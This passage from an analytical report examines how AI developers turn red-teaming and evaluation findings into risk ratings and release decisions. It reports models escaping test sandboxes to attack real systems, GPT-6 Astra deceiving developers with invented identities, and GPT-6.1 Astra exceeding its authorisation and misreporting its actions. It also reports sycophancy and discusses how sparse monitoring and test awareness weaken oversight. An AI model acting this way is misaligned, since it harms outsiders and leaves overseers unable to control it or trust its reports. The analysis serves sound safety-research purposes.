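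Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Serious help with a weapon would probably take repeated conversations over weeks. The review is reasonable evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence for the red-teaming transcripts. An attacker with a red-teaming job would have had an excuse to ask about weapons, and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. If 35 of them had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. The review also depends on how often Sonnet 5 overlooks a dangerous conversation.

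The review found no clear misuse, but Anthropic still raised an earlier risk rating. Its first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was still open, rated the risk of its models helping people make known biological or chemical weapons as "very low". Anthropic now rates the risk in February as "low". Its rating of the risk from misaligned models also rose from "very low" to "low" in August, but mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

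Revising the February rating was reasonable even without evidence of harm, because the rating describes what could happen with the safeguards in place. An assessor who learns that a safeguard was missing has to raise the estimate for that period.

The full assessment had missed the gap as well. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Omitting a scenario like this can make a risk estimate too low. Outside reviewers would have trouble spotting the omission if they saw only the developer's report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The assessment has to start from a list of everyone who can reach the model, including staff, contractors and testers, and establish which safeguards apply to each.

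Anthropic acknowledges that the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist. In April 2026, after an outside tip, it had already confirmed another failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. One of those models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was available through that route without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of the problem.

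### An update that passed its checks

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users, even though the pre-release checks ran as intended. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

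The table shows what OpenAI's checks covered and why they did not stop the release.

| Check | What it covered | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Too narrow and shallow to catch sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health | No release test for sycophancy |
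| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on sessions with experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some experts sensed a problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |

OpenAI reserves red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, and it does not mention red teaming in its account of this update. The case is therefore evidence more about the limits of testing in general than about red teaming.

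Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed it as a risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because the test scores and user reactions were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was weak evidence that the model was safe. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and believes this probably made the model more agreeable. It then judged the result partly by the same kind of ratings. A sycophantic model should do at least as well on such ratings as a candid one, so a good score could not show that the model was acceptable. The experts' unease was vague, but it was some evidence of a problem, because a well-behaved model would have been less likely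 to cause it.

Testing each change separately did not reveal the sycophancy either. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

The problem became clear in real use within two days. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. This failure was easy to notice because it was common and visible to users. The missing biological filter caused no problems for ordinary contractors to report, and it stayed off for eleven months.

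Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI announced these plans within a week of starting the rollback, so they are evidence of what it intended at the time.

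OpenAI also admitted that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although many people had begun to use ChatGPT for it. A risk assessor could have learned this from usage records before the update. When more people ask for personal advice, there are more chances for accidents, even if the model stays the same.

### The misuse that investigators found

AI companies also investigate people who misuse their products, work known as threat intelligence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of these operations the individual requests looked harmless, whereas many red-team tests use a single, openly harmful request.

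A studio in China used Claude to pose as human users on more than 20 dating apps. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception was not apparent from any single exchange, so a judge grading the exchanges one by one would have found little to mark as harmful.

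Anthropic also found people developing conventional weapons, a category of misuse it had not identified in its earlier threat reports. A group in Yemen worked on guided rockets and divided the work between sessions to hide its purpose. Safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic had only recently introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. It developed new tests of models' ability to help with conventional weapons alongside the September report, after it already had evidence of this misuse.

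Tests of cyber capability often measure whether a model can find or exploit a software flaw. Anthropic's investigators see a greater risk in AI's help throughout an operation, which lets attackers move faster and reach more targets with fewer people. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. This supports Murray and colleagues' decision to model the whole attack, but a few cases are not enough to estimate the number of attackers, which their model requires.

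The biological cases also differed from what most tests cover. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial also studied novices. The people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and the company does not claim they intended harm. In the first two cases, the classifiers blocked a grant application or limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. In the other three, the classifiers allowed research that could have medical or harmful uses. Anthropic says they were working as designed in two of these three cases, which involved venoms and toxins.

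Blocking a request does not necessarily prevent harm. In the first case, the scientists reached Claude through a service whose developers had built a way to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. A red team would count Claude's refusal as a success for the safeguard, but the user could still get an answer elsewhere. To estimate how much harm the safeguard prevents, an assessor has to know what other models would provide.

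These cases prove that people attempt certain kinds of misuse, but without a comparison group they cannot show how much Claude helped. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable classes of model. That is encouraging, but how much misuse the search missed is unknown, and the public had no access to Mythos.

### What incident records leave out

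A full risk assessment has to cover the tests themselves, because testing is also a use of the model and some tests in 2026 harmed outsiders. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the open internet in four cybersecurity evaluations, and that some attacked real systems. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since asked outside organisations that test models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

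These incidents were discovered late. In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that an incident from April had gone unnoticed for about three months. The company had begun its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar also asked whether the three incidents known at the time were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January, which it had discovered only in August.

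Companies also miss incidents that leave no trace or that nobody examines. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors reads only 0.2% of some kinds of internal traffic. If it picks exchanges independently, an AI agent would need about 350 harmful exchanges for the monitor to have a 50% chance of reading one, and the monitor would still have to recognise the harm. Anthropic discovered unmonitored agents on a sensitive computing cluster only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

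Outsiders then depend on what a company publishes. Anthropic picked the September cases because they were notable and novel, so their proportions do not show how common each kind of misuse is. Its recent search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions is more useful for estimating frequency because it covered a defined group and period. The search found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science.

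Anthropic has also withheld some incidents. It asked a Claude model to review the August report's section on misalignment, and the model's review listed one fully redacted incident among the most informative. The Next Web reports that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but rivals may have had just as many failures. Ranking companies by their disclosed incidents would penalise those that search hardest and publish most.

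We could learn little about rare catastrophes even from complete records. By the rule of three, a year without a catastrophe shows only that the rate is below about three a year, with 95% confidence. According to thezvi, Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, as a high estimate for a catastrophe involving novel biological weapons, though thezvi considers this too low. To establish from experience alone that the rate was below 0.2% a year, we would need about 1,500 years without a catastrophe, with no change in the technology or its users. An unlikely catastrophe can still be a large risk. Anthropic notes that even a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage.

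Records are more useful for the earlier links in the risk chain, where failures are more common. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, the biological classifiers were off for about 11 of the 14 months between their introduction and the August report's cut-off date. An assessor could not apply that figure to other routes, since this one was discovered only because it had failed. Auditing a random sample of routes would give a better estimate of how often safeguards are missing.

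## From findings to release decisions: case reports from developers, evaluators and regulators

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can patch it and release the model, add protections, hold the model back, or decide that the jailbreak doesn't matter. The red-team result is the same in every case, so justifying any of these decisions takes a further premise that red teaming alone usually can't supply.

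| Route to a decision | Premise it adds to the finding | What would undermine the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the failure and test again | The fix also stops related failures that nobody has tried | Another way to cause the same harm |
| Treat the model as past a capability threshold and add safeguards | The new safeguards are strong enough for that capability | Attackers more capable than the safeguards allow for |
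| Argue that the model is too weak to matter | Testers got close to the most that attackers could get from it | A better elicitation method |
| Argue that the safeguards hold | The tested attacks resemble real ones, and the safeguards run everywhere | An unfiltered route, as on Anthropic's feedback platforms |
| Weigh everything in a safety case | The scenarios are complete and the total risk is acceptable | A missing scenario, or a limit that nobody has justified |

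### Fixing a failure and testing again

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how the first premise can fail. In July, models taking an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation, network controls and monitoring. It restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 20 September, an AI agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a configuration error in another part of the network, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

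The repairs left this route open, though they may well have closed the one the models used in July. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, to find routes that nobody has listed yet.

OpenAI retests its defences by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, to check that they still fail, and by launching a new wave of attacks with its latest automated attackers. Only the new attacks provide evidence about jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. In CAISI's hijacking tests, for example, a new attack succeeded in 81% of attempts against an agent that resisted most of the known attacks.

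### When nobody can rule the capability out

Some developers add safeguards before they know that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called ASL-3, which are meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out that the model needed these protections, though it did not claim that Opus 4 could help someone build a biological weapon. It could still rule this need out for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, which kept the less extensive ASL-2 protections.

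One of the tests behind this distinction was an uplift trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% (± 11 points) with Sonnet 4 and 63% (± 13 points) with Opus 4. Every plan written with Opus 4 contained critical failures.

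Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 in this trial was an uplift of 2.8 times the control score, or 70%. Opus 4's uplift was below the threshold at 2.53 times, but 70% was within its margin of error. The top of Sonnet 4's range was 53%. The trial could therefore support the claim that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, but not the same claim about Opus 4.

Red teaming produced similar evidence. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models for three days and concluded that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. They also found errors that would have stopped many attackers. Their red teaming showed which steps the model could help with, and the trial added a comparison with people who didn't have the model.

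OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

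OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and monitored all use of Astra as an agent, including in training. The designation followed on 1 September.

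The early pause was possible because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to development as well as release. For models at the "High" level, it requires OpenAI to sufficiently minimise the risks before deployment. For models at the higher "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

OpenAI published a good deal of evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws could have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected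 operating system.

These are strong existence proofs. But the first definition of Critical refers to "many" systems, and the announcement describes full attacks on only one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that the ability would extend to other targets. If that judgement was wrong, the model got stronger safeguards than it needed, which is a much less serious mistake than giving it safeguards that were too weak.

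### Evidence that the safeguards are enough

OpenAI released Astra after classifying it as Critical. To do so, it also had to decide that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it published less evidence for that decision than for the classification. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Separate classifiers check what the model lets through, and how much they help depends on whether they fail on the same requests as the model. If they missed one in twenty of the requests that got past the model (an invented figure), only about 0.4% of all requests would succeed. If whatever got past the model always got past the classifiers too, the figure would stay at 8.5%. An assessor would need the success rate against the whole system, which OpenAI left for the system card, a more detailed document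 it planned to publish at launch.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face incident and added decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Neither model had its production safeguards. The announcement does not give the number of tests. With 95% confidence, Astra's true rate would be below 14% if there were 20 tests and below 1% if there were 300. Either would be a clear improvement on 56%, but the difference between 14% and 1% matters for a model that can break into well-protected systems.

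Some of the protection comes from limiting who can use the capability. OpenAI planned to give its most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, then to people who defend computer systems. This lowers N, the number of attempts in the risk chain. Red teaming the model would not show how well OpenAI vets users.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, the company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July incident. The models involved were running in an internal test, where those safeguards did not apply. As with Anthropic's missing filter, an estimate of how well a safeguard works applies only where the safeguard is switched on.

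### A model held back for how it behaved

OpenAI was due to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but withdrew it on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and the other testing how it reported its own actions. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Jain also said the model did not check back for further directions.

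In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, no finding led a developer to withhold a model. This case shows that findings can have that effect, at least when they concern a model's own conduct. A developer can counter a dangerous skill by restricting access or blocking requests, but it is harder to build a filter against a model that exceeds its instructions while doing legitimate work. OpenAI also monitors Astra models for such behaviour and can stop them, but it acknowledges that monitoring cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable.

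Beaumont's report gives Jain's verdict but no failure rates or pass mark. An outsider therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was slightly or much worse than its predecessor, or whether a future model with the same scores would also be held back. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, so the decision sent the model back for fixes and retesting.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is also an incomplete standard, because the predecessor may not be acceptable either. On the day OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes the finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue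 against accurate security reviews.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, partly because of its perfect record with the decoys. Both sets of results may be correct, because OpenAI tested whether the model would attack the security systems around a task, while AISI placed it in a simulated software supply chain. The model often seemed to realise it was in a simulation, which makes AISI's results harder to apply to real use. But AISI's Robert Kirk remained concerned because the model's reasoning was uncertain, and it attacked targets it had described as real.

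### Reviews at three stages

OpenAI now requires evidence about a model at earlier stages as well as at public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

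| Stage | What OpenAI mainly relies on | Evidence it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | Attempts by teams of its own models to escape or reach the internet |
| Use by employees | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests for specific failures, replays of past coding sessions, and checks on whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Use by outsiders | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Automated attacks, outside testing of the most capable models, and a review of the alerts from internal use |

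The order makes sense because the model gets more access at each stage. Employees use it with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so a model that exceeds its instructions could do damage before release. OpenAI acknowledges that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm during research, so it relies on isolation at that stage. By the time the public gets the model, the company also has records of how it behaved in real work.

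OpenAI also says a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In the September incident, the monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job went on for another two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 reports that a job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. This automatic stop probably matters more than the 35-second response, because most of the delay in September came before the order to halt.

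How much protection this procedure gives depends on what counts as passing, and neither EconoTimes nor 日本時事新聞 reports any scores a model must reach at a review. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says that stronger evidence requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence to proceed. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that the requirements affect release decisions.

### One threat model, from test scores to a rating

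Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* shows more of the reasoning that leads from test results to a conclusion about risk. It covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only employees use. It rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The table breaks this assessment down by link in the risk chain and marks the judgements that the evidence does not settle.

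| Link | What Anthropic reported | Judgement involved |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers and attempts (N) | Individuals or small groups with limited resources; past attacks of this kind were rare | How many more people would try if AI made it easier |
| Help from the model (m) | High scores on biology tests, and a 2.53-fold uplift in planning with Opus 4 | Whether tests on safer substitute tasks represent the real ones |
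| Safeguards (f) | Classifiers that Anthropic checks through bug bounties and other red teaming, vetting of exempt users, searches for public jailbreaks | Which jailbreaks matter, and whether the classifiers run on every route |
| Success of the attack (q) | Disagreement among experts about the importance of practical laboratory skill | How far a better plan improves the chance of a working weapon |
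| Harm (D) | Trillions of dollars in lost output from a pandemic like COVID-19 | How much of the damage to attribute to AI |

The first judgement is which threats to prioritise, and Anthropic chooses biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It expects that a catastrophe would take many chemical attacks, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. This seems reasonable for an assessment of catastrophes, but readers can learn little from the rating about the risk of a single chemical attack that kills a few hundred people.

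Anthropic never ran the planning trial on Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered by the report. The company uses cheaper automated tests to confirm that a new model is at least as capable as Opus 4, then applies ASL-3 protections without measuring the uplift. It saves the expensive trials for less capable models that might qualify for weaker protections. This is a sensible way to spend money when choosing protections, but an assessor estimating the remaining risk would want to know how much Opus 4.6 would help a user who got past the safeguards. The 2.53 figure describes a model released nine months earlier.

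The argument that weaker models don't need ASL-3 protections depends more on precise measurement. On one long virology task, the ASL-3 threshold was 0.8, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, the highest of the models with ASL-2 protections. On another, Sonnet 4 scored 0.635 against the same threshold. Haiku 4.5's margin of 0.04 is small compared with the gains from better elicitation in other fields, so the argument also needs support from the rest of the evidence.

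In its argument about safeguards, Anthropic gives particular attention to highly effective universal jailbreaks that are publicly known. This fits the threat model because someone with few resources is more likely to copy a jailbreak than to discover one. Supporting the argument requires evidence of how often such jailbreaks appear and how quickly the company fixes them. A bug bounty can reveal weaknesses, but it doesn't show which jailbreaks people are sharing elsewhere.

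In May 2025, Anthropic expected that checking conversations after the fact might reveal which jailbreaks people were using and how fast they discovered new ones. By February 2026, it had given this monitoring less priority because the results had not been actionable enough. It kept other sources of information, such as threat intelligence, but lost one that might have measured safeguard failures in real use.

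None of these steps produces a number, so the final rating depends on how Anthropic's staff weigh them. If a pandemic caused $10 trillion in damage, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year would mean an expected loss of $10 billion a year, and a 1 in 100,000 chance would mean $100 million. Different readers could call either chance "very low but not negligible". Anthropic acknowledges significant uncertainty about the risk from Opus 4 and later models. It later raised its rating for February after discovering that its filter had been off on the feedback platforms.

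For each risk, the report also distinguishes marginal risk, which is what Anthropic's models add to the risk from everyone else's, from absolute risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten companies offered equally useful help to attackers, each could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, even if the ten together had created a large risk. If developers report only marginal risk, a dangerous industry can therefore look safe.

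A final judgement turns the ratings into a decision. Anthropic considers the risks low for all four of its priority threats, and believes that the benefits of its work to society outweigh the harms because the work keeps the company in a position to do good. This is a kind of acceptance rule, but the benefits include the company's own continued influence. Someone who doubts that Anthropic's influence is good for the world could accept every test result in the report and still reject the conclusion.

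### A true conclusion with too little evidence

METR reviewed another part of the February report, on the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had rated this risk as "very low". METR agreed with the rating but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

One of Anthropic's automated tests was meant to rule out that a model could match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, above the cut-off of 0.6 that the test's designer had chosen by judgement, so the test could no longer rule this out. Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether, with three months of improvements to the surrounding software, the model would have a better than even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none thought so.

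METR found that one of the 16 employees had not answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Even if all 16 had answered no, that would be consistent with up to 17% of similar staff saying yes. A larger survey would narrow that range but still measure only what employees believe. METR cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It recommended more participants, different framing, more detailed response options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

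METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was very low because the model could not fully automate research. It argued that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it, and that this could contribute to the same danger. In the survey, staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, though none of them considered it a replacement for a researcher. These self-reported gains may be too high, but they are some evidence that a model can speed up research without fully automating it.

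Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because of evidence accumulated since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. Months of public use can provide such evidence, but a developer cannot have it before the first release.

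METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version of the report, and published two reviews, one of the original and one of the version with the expected changes. It recommended that people read the review of the original. That review is useful because people who read only the corrected report would not learn that Anthropic had first reached its conclusion on weaker evidence.

### Putting the argument in a safety case

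A safety case makes gaps like these easier to find because the developer has to state each claim and connect it to evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) requires the argument to be defensible, so it has to withstand criticism as well as set out its parts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) limits the argument to one particular deployment of the system, so a case for a chatbot with a filter does not cover the same model when contractors use it without the filter.

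Anthropic's argument about sabotage in the February report has much of this structure. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic makes four main claims about Opus 4.6:

- Experience with earlier models and the way it trained this one give little reason to expect dangerous goals.
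- Its alignment tests found no such goals.
- The model could not have undermined those tests.
- The model has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and to carry out long tasks on its own.

It then considers eight ways in which sabotage could happen, such as hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models.

If a red team tries to provoke sabotage and fails, that supports the claim that the model has no dangerous goals. But a model that recognised the test and behaved well would give the same result, so the support is only as strong as the evidence that the model could not undermine its tests. If a later experiment weakens that evidence, a reader can see which other claims to reconsider. This dependence is easy to miss in a report that just lists test results.

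OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

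OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new kinds of behaviour appear at each level of capability. This limitation is serious because the argument for a new AI model often has to rely on tests run on that model in the previous few weeks. A safety case may still be worth writing because it shows where evidence is missing, but presenting an argument in this form does not by itself make its conclusion more probable.

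### Who has to prove what

Critics and developers often disagree about what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Weak testing favours release if a developer may release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, but it favours delay or stronger safeguards if the developer must first show that the model is safe.

The uplift trial for Opus 4 shows how much can depend on who has the burden of proof. The threshold corresponded to a score of 70%, and the margin of error was 13 points. If the control score and the margin stayed the same, a model would have to score more than 83% to show that it is above the threshold, or less than 57% to show that it is below. With any score in between, the decision would go against whoever had the burden of proof. Opus 4 scored 63%, so a critic who had to prove danger would have failed, and so would a developer who had to prove safety.

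Better measurement makes the burden of proof less important. With four times as many participants, the margin would have fallen to about 6.5 points, and the same score of 63% would have been just low enough to place Opus 4 below the threshold. Anthropic might then have had a case for weaker protections. Developers therefore have a reason to pay for larger trials if they have to prove safety, and to keep trials small if they can wait for others to prove danger.

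Anthropic took on the burden of proof when it chose protections for Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same with Astra in August. Anthropic was less strict in its assessment of automated research, where it kept the "very low" rating even after the model had passed the score meant to rule out a much milder ability, matching one entry-level employee. This difference can reasonably be defended, because the rating concerned a far greater ability, automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large teams of top researchers. But METR's review shows that the remaining evidence was not enough to support the rating without information from outside the report.

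The standard of proof can also depend on how much harm each of the two mistakes would do, as in Kaur's decision rule. Extra safeguards on Astra interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. OpenAI accepted this and expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. When a safeguard causes little disruption compared with the possible harm, it makes sense to require it on weak evidence of danger. Withholding a model altogether is more disruptive, so it is harder to justify on a suspicion alone.

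*Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. This requirement does not settle who judges the explanation. Under OpenAI's framework, the company itself makes this judgement, although it profits from a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

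The journalist Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra, but that no private company should make such decisions. Each developer has a financial reason to offer the best model available, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic after the withdrawal. Even if OpenAI continues to act responsibly, a competitor may not. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. That would deal with the conflict of interest, but officials would have the same inconclusive test results and still need a rule for deciding when evidence is insufficient.

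The European Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to carry out a full risk assessment, so adversarial testing alone isn't enough. California has a transparency law for the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under both sets of rules. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight, a risk that testing only the finished product would miss.

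In November 2026, California's attorney general announced a lawsuit over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. Its evidence comes from incidents that have already happened, so it does not have to estimate whether such failures are possible, but it may still have to show how serious they are.

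New laws increasingly rely on companies' own safety frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what 12 frameworks commit each company to do. It uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from established risk management and divided between identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

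This division helps separate promises that are easy to confuse. A company can commit to red teaming without committing to change its risk model when the red team finds something new. If testers discover that several harmless-looking requests add up to help with an attack, the company can block that sequence and leave its list of scenarios unchanged. For the finding to affect the risk assessment, someone has to add the scenario, revise the estimate of how often safeguards fail, and check whether the total risk is still acceptable. Even if a framework requires all of this, outsiders need some way to check that the company does it.

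OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first outside organisations that will work within the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, conversations with employees, a procedure for disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors with this access could look for faults that testing a finished model cannot reveal, such as a safeguard missing from an internal route. They could also check how OpenAI counts its own evidence, as METR did for Anthropic's survey when it found the missing answer.
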